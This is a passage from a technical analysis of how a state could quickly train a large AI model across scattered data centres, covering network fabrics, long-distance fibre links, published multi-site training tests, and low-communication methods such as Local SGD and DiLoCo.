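A low-bandwidth network therefore slows training considerably but does not prevent it. The state could accept the slower training, use low-communication training between groups of servers inside the building, or install a high-bandwidth fabric. For 60,000 chips at 800 Gbit/s each, a new fabric would need between 1,400 and 4,700 switches (see the table above), plus transceivers, cables and possibly network cards. A simpler layout would reduce the work. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*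 (2025) describes a cluster with a "rails-only" network, in which GPUs in the same position in each server share a set of switches and the sets are not linked. This saved switches and wiring but slightly reduced performance when traffic had to cross from one set to another.

Many recent inference sites may need none of this. DeepSeek found that serving its large mixture-of-experts models also depends heavily on bandwidth and latency, and Meta designs its networks for both training and inference. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes data centres with 800 Gbit/s per GPU on a two-tier network, built to switch between training and other work. An inspector would have to look at an inference site's switches and cables to determine whether it could be used for training, because its current use would not be enough to tell.

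Boxed chips have no fabric, and they also need servers, power and cooling. Chips in small server rooms are usually already running, and a room of 512 GPUs would need only about 24 switches for a full two-tier fabric. But a small room is still limited by its number of GPUs. One with fewer than 200 H100s could not hold the trillion-parameter model during training, so it would have to split each copy of the model with other sites over long-distance links. For rooms that small, moving the machines to a larger building may be better.

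### How long a fabric takes to install and debug

The fastest well-documented build is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which connected 100,000 GPUs with a three-tier Ethernet network. Nvidia reports that constructing the building and the machine took 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Nvidia does not say how many of the GPUs were in use at that point. xAI had its supplier's help and all the parts it needed, which a state in a breakout might not have.

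Imbue had a harder time with a cluster one twenty-fifth the size. About 10% of the machines failed to start. The network's management software could not find any of the 320 switches, because a design error in the top tier had produced eight separate networks instead of one. After technicians rewired it, nearly every port reported overheating, because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front. Many links then failed intermittently, but only under load. Once about a tenth of the network had problems, automatic rerouting could no longer work around them. Engineers eventually flooded every port with data, kept those that did not fail and set the rest aside for repair.

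Any one of these faults can slow the whole run. At Imbue, a dead switch in the upper tiers could cut training to less than a tenth of its expected speed, and a faulty link typically cut it to 60–80%. The company could still run training jobs on 100 to 200 of its 511 machines while repairs continued. Imbue says the project took a few months, including training a 70-billion-parameter model, but doesn't say how long the network took.

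Newer equipment tolerates faults much better. When a transceiver failed repeatedly during a 50,000-GPU run at OpenAI, throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. In a 75,000-GPU run, operators rebooted four upper-tier switches without stopping the job, and they now leave unreliable links between switches in service until they can be repaired. This tolerance requires recent network cards and suitable switches. A team adapting an ordinary Ethernet network would have more work to do. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that IBM had to add congestion controls to its production cloud, after first tuning them on a separate test cluster.

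Installing the network at each site would probably take from three weeks to three or four months if the equipment is already on hand. Finishing in close to three weeks would require an experienced team and a tested design. If equipment is scarce, waiting for it could take longer than installing it.

Most of this time belongs to S₀, the set-up time without scattering, rather than to dispersal delay, because boxed chips would need a fabric even if they all went into one building. Separate sites can also install their fabrics at the same time, while other crews work on the links between them. Scattering adds to the delay mainly if the state has too few skilled engineers to work at every site at once.

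## Fibre links between data centres

Inside a data centre, transceivers usually send data by varying the brightness of light, which works over a few kilometres at most. To link sites tens to thousands of kilometres apart, operators use coherent optics (*Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, 2026). Coherent equipment encodes data in the phase of the light wave (its position within its cycle) as well as its strength, so each wavelength can carry more data over a longer distance.

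### What one pair of fibres can carry

Links between cities normally use fibres in pairs, one strand for each direction. Each strand carries dozens of wavelengths at once, each a separate channel.

In an 800 Gbit/s channel, the light takes one of 16 combinations of phase and strength, which encodes four bits. The transmitter does this in two polarisations (directions in which the wave vibrates), so each symbol carries eight bits. Cisco (2026) lists a rate of 118 billion symbols per second for the 800ZR standard, which gives a total of 944 Gbit/s. The data takes up 800 Gbit/s of this, and most of the rest goes to error correction. The receiver measures the phase by comparing the incoming light with its own laser, and a processor then removes the distortion the fibre added.

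Long-distance systems use two ranges of wavelengths, the C-band and the L-band. By the figures in Gazettabyte's *Ciena sends a 1.6T optical lambda over a 470km link*, each band is 4.8 terahertz wide. If an 800 Gbit/s channel occupies 150 gigahertz, the two bands together have room for 64:

64 × 800 Gbit/s = 51.2 Tbit/s in each direction.

Working systems come close to this or exceed it. Internet2, the American research network, reached 57.6 Tbit/s on a single fibre pair over 300 kilometres, according to Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*. Packing the channels more tightly gives 64 Tbit/s, according to Lightwave's *Coherent* (2025). Cisco's *Achieving Cutting-Edge Speed* demonstrates that capacity over 1,260 kilometres of specialised fibre. Ciena's newest channels carry 1.6 Tbit/s each, so 48 of them would give a pair 76.8 Tbit/s.

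These capacities are large compared with what training needs. A single fibre pair would be enough for the earlier two-site example to reach its efficiency factor of 0.97, and a long-distance cable often contains dozens or hundreds of strands.

### Amplifiers and pluggable modules

Light in ordinary fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of power per kilometre, so after 80 kilometres only about 2.5% is left. Operators therefore place amplifiers in huts along the route. At 80-kilometre spacing, a 1,000-kilometre link needs 12 huts between its ends. Each amplifier strengthens all the wavelengths in a band at once without turning them into electrical signals, so it adds hardly any delay. But it adds noise, which builds up from hut to hut until the receiver can no longer distinguish 16 combinations. Over longer routes, operators have to use simpler symbols and accept a lower speed.

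Coherent equipment used to fill its own shelves in a rack, but manufacturers have shrunk it to a pluggable module, a transceiver that fits directly into a port on a switch or router. The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry standards body, wrote the main specifications. OIF (2024) announced the 800 Gbit/s version, and Semiconductor Today's *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA, doubling capacity per wavelength* (2026) reported its successor.

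| Standard | Published | Speed per wavelength | Symbols per second | Longest amplified link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400ZR | 2020 | 400 Gbit/s | 60 billion | 120 km |
| 800ZR | October 2024 | 800 Gbit/s | 118 billion | 120 km |
| 1600ZR | September 2026 | 1,600 Gbit/s | 240 billion | 120 km |

The 120-kilometre limit applies to a single stretch of fibre with no amplifier huts along it. For longer routes, manufacturers sell related modules, usually labelled ZR+, with stronger error correction. Juniper gives a reach of 450 kilometres at 800 Gbit/s, 900 at 600 Gbit/s and 1,800 at 400 Gbit/s. At 800 Gbit/s, Cisco (2026) gives a reach of over 1,000 kilometres, and Nokia's *ICE-X 800G ZR/ZR+* gives over 1,700. These are all manufacturers' figures, and the actual reach depends on the fibre and the amplifiers.

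A state with only the weaker modules would lose little efficiency. At 400 Gbit/s per channel, 64 channels carry 25.6 Tbit/s, which lowers the efficiency factor in the two-site example from 0.97 to 0.94. Lighting a second pair of fibres would make up the difference.

The number of modules is also modest. A state that joined 22 sites in a ring, with one fully equipped fibre pair on each of the 22 links and 64 modules at each end, would need 2,816 modules. Four pairs per link would take 11,264. By comparison, a single 65,536-chip fabric of the kind described earlier can need 393,216 transceivers, although those are simpler and short-range.

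### Delay, and what hollow-core fibre would gain

Ordinary fibre delays a signal by about 5 microseconds per kilometre, which is trivial for two sites but adds up in a ring. A ring all-reduce among 22 sites takes 42 rounds, so if neighbouring sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, latency adds about 0.2 seconds to each all-reduce.

Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass. Light travels almost 50% faster in air, which cuts the delay to about 3.3 microseconds per kilometre and would cut the ring's delay from 0.2 seconds to 0.14. That saving hardly matters for a training step lasting several seconds. It is more useful for traffic with many small exchanges, or for placing two buildings of one cluster further apart.

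The lower loss may matter more. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southampton reported a hollow-core fibre that loses only 0.091 decibels per kilometre. With that loss, amplifier huts could stand more than twice as far apart. Air also distorts strong signals much less than glass does. Microsoft announced in late 2024 that it would install 15,000 kilometres of hollow-core fibre within two years. But a state can't convert the glass fibre already in the ground, so it would have to lay new cable to get any of these benefits. In a breakout, that would probably take more time than it saved.

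### Renting, lighting and laying

The set-up delay depends mostly on how much of the link already exists. A state can use capacity a carrier already operates, put equipment on dark fibre (strands in the ground that carry no traffic), or lay new cable.

**Existing capacity** is the quickest to obtain. A carrier whose amplifiers are already running can open another channel by adding a module at each end, if the fibre has spare wavelengths. Customers can rent such channels from carriers such as South Korea's KT, which offers them to AI data centres at 400 and 800 Gbit/s, up from about 100, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. A customer would need 64 of the 800 Gbit/s channels to match one full fibre pair. Carriers have generally planned their networks years ahead, and *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2025) argues that AI training,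 which needs a link for some months, calls for much faster provisioning. Commercial orders typically take weeks to months. A government could order carriers to reassign working channels from their current users, which might take only days.

Another drawback of channels that carry a mix of customers' traffic is lost packets. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) analyses the effect on RoCE, the protocol that many AI clusters use. In the common form of RoCE, a sender that learns of a lost packet resends that packet and every packet sent after it.

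1. On a 400 Gbit/s route with a round trip of 56 milliseconds, about 311,000 packets are in transit before the sender can learn of a loss.
2. If the route loses one packet in 100,000, an ordinary rate for shared networks, each 100,000 new packets cause about 311,000 to be sent again.
3. The sender therefore transmits about 411,000 packets to deliver 100,000, and only 24% of the bandwidth does useful work.

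By the same reasoning, a 1,000-kilometre link with a 10-millisecond round trip would keep about 64%. Resending only the missing packets avoids most of the waste, as does reserving a channel for a single user, because such channels rarely lose packets to congestion. Packet loss is therefore a reason for a state to reserve whole wavelengths for training, but it would not stop the state from using the carriers' fibre.

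**Dark fibre** gives the user the whole spectrum of a strand, but takes more work. Technicians have to find a continuous pair along the route, join and test its sections, install amplifiers in every hut, and add the modules at the ends. Internet2 began its project in 2025 and had finished the 300-kilometre link when Deaton wrote about it on 1 December, so the work took less than a year, including design and purchasing. Two of the five planned sites were then connected. Deaton's *Midyear Update on Building the Future of R&E Networking Together*, from June 2026, describes a 138 Tbit/s network linking all five over more than 3,400 kilometres of routes. Internet2 was working to an ordinary commercial schedule, and a state that already had the amplifiers and modules, and could put a crew at every hut, might do it in one to three months.

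**New cable** is the slowest option because it requires digging. Spread Networks took roughly a year and a half to lay 825 miles (about 1,330 kilometres) of cable for financial traders between Chicago and New Jersey, and opened the line in August 2010. Permits can take most of a year before digging starts. American federal agencies, for example, have 270 days by law to decide on an application to place communications equipment on federal land, and a long route also needs consent from states, towns and landowners.

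A government in a hurry could waive its own permits and dig at many points at once. It would seldom need a whole new route. Usually it would only have to connect a data centre to the nearest long-distance cable, and a spur of ten or twenty kilometres might take weeks rather than a year. Remote sites are the exception, and AI campuses in the United States are moving to places with spare power, far from the established network hubs. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) describes lenders paying for new cable to reach these campuses. Each of these commercial routes shortens a later breakout, because the cable will already be in the ground.

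### Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

The largest publicly described link for AI training joins Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel from one to the other. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's AI wide area network, which connects these and other sites over 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre.

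That figure is less impressive than it sounds if Microsoft counts every strand separately, as is usual in the industry. A single cable with 171 strands between the two sites would then reach that total. Microsoft has not published the network's bandwidth, which would be a better guide to what it can do.

Microsoft's accounts also differ on how much of the fibre is new. Its post on the network's architecture refers to over 120,000 new fibre miles delivered in a year. In the longer feature, Microsoft says it built some of the cable for this purpose and had acquired the rest years earlier. The feature's account fits the speed of the project better, and it suggests that even a company with Microsoft's resources saves time by reusing old fibre.

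Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites would work together as one "superfactory", but the Wisconsin site wasn't finished yet. Its equipment started up in April 2026, according to TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, and Microsoft declared the site complete in June, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the Atlanta site has 769,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as when it opened, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the Wisconsin site has 446,000. Together they have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips in mainland China.

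Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, the likely user of both sites, appears to have named a model trained across them or published the speed of such a run. The network is good evidence that a company can build such a link, but so far it gives no measure of η.

### WhiteFiber's 83-kilometre link

WhiteFiber, a much smaller cloud company, has published more numbers. Its link joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart in Georgia and has been on sale to customers since October 2026. It carries 136 Tbit/s each way with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026). Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the switches, so these are a vendor's figures.

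The delay is easy to check. Light needs 0.83 milliseconds for the return trip, and the equipment adds less than a tenth to that.

The bandwidth is also plausible, and less remarkable than it sounds. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the link uses 12 strands of dark fibre from the network company Zayo. That makes six pairs carrying about 23 Tbit/s each, less than half of what Internet2 gets from one pair over a longer distance. In July, after the link reached 111 Tbit/s in tests, WhiteFiber (2026) described this as roughly double the capacity of comparable field trials. If those tests used the same 12 strands, each pair carried only about 19 Tbit/s, so the comparison makes the link seem more impressive than it is.

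The harder engineering problem is congestion. When a switch inside a building is about to overflow, it can warn the senders within microseconds. Over 83 kilometres, the warning takes at least 0.83 milliseconds to reach the senders and have an effect back at the switch. At full speed, another 14 gigabytes arrive in that time. DriveNets uses switches with unusually large memories to hold such bursts. A team that connected two sites through ordinary data-centre switches might lose packets even with plenty of bandwidth.

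At 136 Tbit/s, two sites could exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.12 seconds, but nobody has shown this at scale. According to DriveNets (2026), the engineers compared the link with a single site using one rack of GPUs at each end. One rack per site cannot come close to filling the link, so the test does not show how the network behaves when thousands of GPUs send data at once.

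### China's backbone and computing hubs

In China, three state-owned carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) run the long-distance network, so the government would not have to negotiate for capacity. The country had about 1.14 million kilometres of long-distance cable at the end of 2023, according to the industry ministry, which counts each cable once regardless of how many strands it contains. If the cables averaged only 24 strands, they would contain about 27 million kilometres of fibre, some 140 times the length of Microsoft's AI network.

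The state has also been planning data centres and the links between them together. In February 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and three other bodies launched the East Data, West Computing programme. It designates eight computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Some hubs are near big cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, while others are in provinces with cheap power and land, such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. Horinger, where Huawei has the large site described earlier, is one of the ten clusters.

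The programme has network targets. An action plan of October 2023 called for direct links between the hubs' clusters by 2025, with a delay of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. A policy document of December 2023 added a goal of 20 milliseconds between hubs, to be met first in demonstration areas. Even at 20 milliseconds per round, latency would add only 0.84 seconds to an all-reduce around a ring of 22 sites, and a sensible ring would mostly link sites with much shorter delays between them.

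Bandwidth matters more, and the carriers' own upgrades help provide it. In 2024 China Mobile opened a backbone between provinces that uses 400 Gbit/s channels. With 80 channels on each fibre, a pair can carry 32 Tbit/s, which is what the two-site example needs to keep its loss to 5%. Carriers usually buy the modules at each end only as traffic grows, so many of those channels may not have them yet. But the amplifiers along the route, which take the most work to install, would already be running. A separate state research network, the Future Network Test Facility, has more than 55,000 kilometres of optical links between 40 cities.

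The number of spare fibre strands reaching each AI site is not public, and this is the main uncertainty about China's set-up delay. Sites in the ten clusters are the most likely to have spare strands. The smaller computing centres that cities have built may have only an ordinary connection, though most are within a few kilometres of a carrier's exchange. China would therefore probably need modules, amplifiers and short spurs to link most of its large sites, but few new cables between cities. If it had the equipment in stock, linking those sites might take one to three months.

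## Training across sites with an exchange at every step

In synchronous multi-site training, the sites combine their gradients at every step, just as the racks in one building do. The model learns as much from each operation as it would in a single cluster, so the efficiency factor falls below 1 only when chips wait for the network. Engineers can also keep training recipes they have already tested in one building. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), Meta considers only exact methods of this kind for its own runs, because approximate ones would complicate its model developers' tuning and debugging.

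### Adding up first, and sending in pieces

Sixty thousand H100s at one site could hold 300 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If every copy sent its own gradient to a second site, 300 gradients of 16 terabits each would cross the link at every step. Developers avoid this with a hierarchical all-reduce:

1. Within each site, the copies add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with the site's total for one small slice of the model.
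2. Each chip exchanges its slice with the chip that holds the same slice at the other site, and both add the two together.
3. Within each site, the chips pass the finished slices around until every copy has the whole result.

Only the second stage uses the long link, which carries one gradient each way per step regardless of how many chips each site has. The earlier two-site example assumed this.

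The sites can also send the gradient in pieces during the backward pass, so that sending overlaps with computing. Only the first layer's gradient, which is ready last, has no computation left to overlap with.

If a sender waits for each piece of data to arrive before sending the next, the link carries only one piece per delay, so smaller pieces lower the transfer rate. Over 500 kilometres the delay is 2.5 milliseconds, and 8-megabyte pieces limit a network card that could send 50 gigabytes per second to 3.2. Li and colleagues put spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre between two clusters and found that large messages used the link much better than small ones. Even so, a two-gigabyte all-reduce needed manual tuning at distances over 100 kilometres.

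Network cards have a similar limit. An RDMA sender keeps a record of packets that the receiver has not yet acknowledged, and it stops sending when the record is full. Nvidia's ConnectX-6 card can track 512 packets per connection when it spreads them over several paths, which is about 2 megabytes. At 200 kilometres, where the delay is one millisecond, that caps each connection at 16 Gbit/s. At 1,000 kilometres the cap would be about 3 Gbit/s.

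Engineers can get around this by opening more connections or changing the protocol. *MatchRDMA* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that optical equipment at the sending site acknowledge the packets itself, at a rate the receiving site can absorb. In the paper's simulations, this raised throughput by up to 20 times compared with conventional RDMA.

A state could take most of these techniques from existing software. Nvidia's training library, Megatron-Core, includes hierarchical all-reduce and overlapped sending, though a state using other makers' chips would have to adapt them.

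### Large runs over short distances, small runs over long ones

Google trained its first Gemini models synchronously across several data centres. Its technical report describes "superpods" of 4,096 TPUs with data parallelism between them, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said the run used several sites with several clusters at each. Google did not give the distances between sites or the run's efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that the chips used to train the later Gemini 2.5 were in two to four neighbouring buildings.

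Since Llama 4, Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, with data parallelism between the buildings and all other forms of parallelism inside them. About 11% of the traffic crosses from one building to another. But the buildings must be close together, because 99% of packets arrive within 85 microseconds, and light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in that time.

Nvidia tested a much longer link with far fewer chips. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Chicago, then on 1,536 GPUs there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Splitting the job kept over 96% of the single site's throughput, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. A 4% loss of throughput would add about four days to a 100-day run. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice what 1,000 kilometres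 of fibre requires, so the cable probably followed a much longer route.

The test is good evidence that latency over such a distance does little harm. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because Nvidia gives neither the link's capacity nor the batch size, and 3,072 chips take a long time to complete each step. If the chips were H100s and the batch held 9 million tokens, a step would last about 12 seconds, long enough for a link of half a terabit per second to send the gradient. Sites with twenty times as many chips would process the same batch in 0.6 seconds and need twenty times the bandwidth.

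Chinese operators have run several tests of similar size. Developing Telecoms carried China Telecom's announcements of two of them, *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* and *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. In both tests, engineers looped the signal through installed fibre to lengthen its path. The Chinese equipment maker ZTE (2026) reported a third test, which used three sites.

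| Test | Distance | GPUs | Model parameters | Link | Throughput compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago–Ashburn | 1,000 km | 3,072 | 340 billion | not given | over 96% |
| Within Tianjin | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion | not given | over 95% |
| Tianjin–Beijing | 500 km | 1,024 | 177 billion | 3.2 Tbit/s | 97–99% |
| Three Chinese sites | 600 km | 1,024 | 70 billion | 12.8 Tbit/s | not given |

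*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a journal article by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei, supports the announcements. The researchers kept the loss to 3% with 1,024 GPUs at two sites 120 kilometres apart. ZTE is less optimistic, saying that long-distance latency has become a key factor in how efficiently the GPUs work.

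The Tianjin–Beijing link had one thirty-second of the bandwidth available on the computing side, or about 3 Gbit/s per GPU. At that ratio, a site with 81,000 chips would need about 250 Tbit/s, which would take five fibre pairs. A larger run would use larger batches, so the true requirement would probably be lower.

Claims about the Future Network Test Facility, a research network that joins 40 Chinese cities, are harder to assess. Its director, Liu Yunjie, says it achieves 98% of a single centre's efficiency, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer*. In China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), Liu says a model with about 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training rounds of 16 seconds each. The same article describes a transfer of 72 terabytes in 1.6 hours, which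 is 100 Gbit/s. At that speed, a 100-billion-parameter gradient takes exactly 16 seconds to send. The match may be a coincidence, but if the exchange is why the rounds take that long, the network is far too slow for a frontier model.

China Unicom (2026) says it trains across regions on mixed types of GPU in production, but gives no efficiency figures. An unsigned online summary, *China Unicom Reaches 45 EFLOPS in AI Computing, Plans 17.5B Yuan*, reports 90% efficiency for a model of 10 billion parameters and 85% for one of 100 billion, using three kinds of chip at four locations. The source is weak, but if these lower figures are right, they may be a better guide than the others, because China's stock of chips is also mixed.

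No published test combines long distances with frontier scale. Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta could support such a test, but the company has released no results.

### A simulation that disagrees

Researchers at Corning, which makes optical fibre, reached a far more pessimistic result in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026). They simulated data-parallel training of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs at two sites. When the sites were less than 10 kilometres apart, the chips hardly waited. At 1,000 kilometres, training on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometres, or 17 times as long with hollow-core fibre. Training time on the slower A100s rose only fourfold, because their longer computation overlaps with more of the delay. In a smaller simulation, doubling the bandwidth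 made almost no difference.

Nvidia measured a slowdown of about 4% at the same distance. The simulation's result probably differs because its software exchanges gradients layer by layer instead of grouping them into larger transfers, which Papavasileiou and colleagues leave to future work.

Such details can greatly change the answer. GPT-3's gradient takes up 350 gigabytes. If software sent it in 3,500 pieces of 100 megabytes and waited 10 milliseconds for a reply to each, latency would add 35 seconds to every step, compared with about 10 milliseconds if it sent them in a continuous stream. A team would probably risk the 26-fold slowdown if it used software that wasn't adapted to long distances. The simulation correctly shows that a given delay slows faster chips more, which matters for a state that wants to train one model on over a million of them.

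### Epoch AI's 23-site design

In 2025, Epoch AI outlined a synchronous training run that would use 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The most spare gas-plant capacity it found at any one location in the United States was about 800 megawatts, so the design would place data centres beside 23 plants in the east of the country and join them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

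The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

1. Training takes 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 100 days at 30% utilisation.
2. At the estimated critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
3. To add no more than 5% to the run, each exchange has to finish in just under a quarter of a second.
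4. The gradient is 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Nearly all of it crosses every link once in each direction, which takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 Pbit/s.
5. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, which brings the exchange to about 220 milliseconds.

The run would therefore take at most five days longer than in a single cluster. This assumes that the chips sit idle throughout each exchange, so overlapping the exchange with computation would shorten the delay.

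Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the cable and $120 million is for switches. This is far less than the $90 billion it estimates for the buildings and the $150 billion for the racks.

Epoch AI's network estimate is too low because it omits coherent modules. At 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s per fibre pair, each link needs about 120 pairs, and the whole ring needs about 350,000 modules. Assuming a price of $5,000 each, the modules would cost about $1.8 billion. The estimate also omits amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to add less than $5 million. But with huts every 80 kilometres, the 240 strands would need more than 14,000 amplifiers. The corrected total is still only around 1% of the cost of the buildings and racks, and a state in a hurry would find it harder to obtain that much equipment than to pay for it.

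### Which of the premises a breakout would lack

A breakout run could be much smaller. Suppose a state has 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 22 sites, running at 50% utilisation. It uses them to train a dense model of 4 trillion parameters with a hundred times GPT-4's computation. By Epoch AI's rule, the critical batch size is about 225 million tokens. Each step then takes six seconds of computation. If the sites form a ring of 10,000 kilometres and the chips wait for every exchange, the results are as follows.

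| Capacity of each link | Time per exchange | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 10 minutes | 0.01 |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 19 seconds | 0.24 |
| 51.2 Tbit/s (one full fibre pair) | 1.2 seconds | 0.83 |
| 205 Tbit/s (four pairs) | 0.35 seconds | 0.95 |

With good overlap, even one pair per link could bring the factor close to 1, but at 3.2 Tbit/s it could not exceed about 0.31, however good the overlap.

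The state would most clearly lack **purpose-built links**. Data centres typically share their long-distance connections with other users, and these connections have limited bandwidth (*GeoPipe*, 2025). *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of Chinese laboratories that wanted to train one model on nine existing clusters. The links between clusters were up to 100 times slower than those inside them, so the laboratories concluded that they could not exchange gradients directly and turned to low-communication training. A state that ordered equipment only after deciding to break out could face a long wait, since manufacturers of optical transport systems have been quoting delivery dates as late as 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro*.

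The links must also have low packet loss. In Meta's simulations of a 100,000-GPU run, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to one millisecond lengthened each step by 7%. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay lengthened each step by 30%.

A state with low-bandwidth links could partly compensate through its choice of model. A mixture-of-experts model with Epoch AI's 72 trillion parameters would have a gradient 18 times larger than the dense model's, and even four pairs per link would give a factor of only about 0.5. The state could train a dense model instead, though that model would probably learn less from the same computation. Or it could run a pipeline between sites. Li, Golden and colleagues found that a pipeline was 49% faster than data parallelism when they trained a 128-expert model on 128 H100s and cut the bandwidth between two clusters to a sixteenth.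 Their simulations with dense models suggest that pipelines lose more performance as the number of buildings grows, so this approach may work better for a few big sites than for 22.

Links are easier to justify for large sites, because every site in a ring must handle the whole gradient, whether it has 500 chips or 100,000. Adding a room of 512 GPUs to the ring would take another 128 modules for a single fibre pair and would increase the state's computing power by 0.03%. A sensible planner would leave such rooms out of the run and include sites as large as Horinger.

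The state can choose **a batch near the critical size**, but the right value is uncertain. The 225 million tokens assumed above are 2.4 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch. If larger batches stopped helping beyond about 17 million tokens, where Merrill and colleagues saw the critical size level off in small models, a step would last less than half a second. The factor with four pairs would then drop to about 0.57, although it would be hard to keep 1.8 million chips busy on such small batches even in one building.

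**Freedom from failures** is the least realistic premise. Epoch AI acknowledges that long links add points of failure, but its five days include no time for broken machines or cut cables. In China Telecom's 120-kilometre test, losing one 800 Gbit/s wavelength cut efficiency by over 40%, and breaks longer than 100 milliseconds could halt training altogether. The company therefore reroutes traffic automatically within 50 milliseconds. (On a link with 64 wavelengths, losing one would matter far less.)

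The nine clusters in *Di-PS* had 41 failures in 33 days, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. In a synchronous run, a failure at one site stops every site until operators repair the failed one or continue without it. If each of 22 sites failed once a week and each failure stopped the run for 15 minutes, the run would lose about 3% of its time. Many of these failures would be chip and server faults that would also interrupt a single cluster, so only failures of links and of coordination between sites add to the delay from spreading the chips out. But a new network would probably fail most often in its first weeks, and this run would last only about four weeks.

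## Training methods that exchange data rarely

If the two sites in the example exchanged data at every step over a 25 Gbit/s link, their chips would be idle more than 98% of the time. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. This avoids most of the wait, but the model learns somewhat less.

### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest training rule. It computes a gradient from a batch of data and subtracts a small multiple of it, the learning rate, from the parameters. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed a version in which K workers follow this rule separately and average their parameters only at every Hth step:

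- ordinary step: x_k ← x_k − γ·g_k
- every Hth step: x_k ← the average of (x_j − γ·g_j) over all K workers

x_k is worker k's parameters, g_k is the gradient from that worker's data, and γ is the learning rate. If H is 1, the method is ordinary synchronous training. If H is the length of the whole run, the workers train separate models and average them once at the end.

The copies drift apart between averages because each one sees different data. Stich proved that their average squared distance from the common mean is at most 4γ²G²H², where γ is the learning rate, G limits the size of the gradients, and H is the number of steps between averages. Doubling H therefore doubles the limit on the distance itself, and halving the learning rate halves it.

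While the copies stay close together, averaging them reduces noise much as a larger batch would. K workers can then learn K times as fast as one, provided that H, the number of steps between exchanges, grows no faster than √(T/(K·b)), where T is the total number of steps and b is each worker's batch size. By this rule, a run with four times as many steps can exchange data half as often, but a run with four times as many workers must exchange it twice as often. The proof covers only convex problems, which have no false low points for training to get stuck in. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so developers have to find a workable H by experiment.

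### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models by using two optimisers, one inside each site and one between sites. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. A round works as follows:

1. All M sites start from the same parameters θ.
2. Site m takes H steps on its own data with AdamW and arrives at θ_m.
3. The site calculates its total change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, known as the outer gradient.
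4. The sites average their changes with an all-reduce: Δ = (1/M)·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_M).
5. Every site applies the same outer update: v ← β·v + Δ, then θ ← θ − α·(Δ + β·v).

The momentum v is a sum of past changes that gives older changes less weight. Douillard and colleagues set β, which controls how quickly that weight shrinks, to 0.9 and the outer learning rate α to 0.7.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and v is 0.05. Site A moves the parameter to 0.90 and site B moves it to 0.94, so the average decrease is 0.08. The new v is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.125, and the parameter falls by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.135, to 0.865. It moves further than either site moved it because earlier rounds pushed in the same direction. Without momentum and with α at 1, the result would be the plain average, 0.92. Plain averaging performed poorly in the paper's tests.

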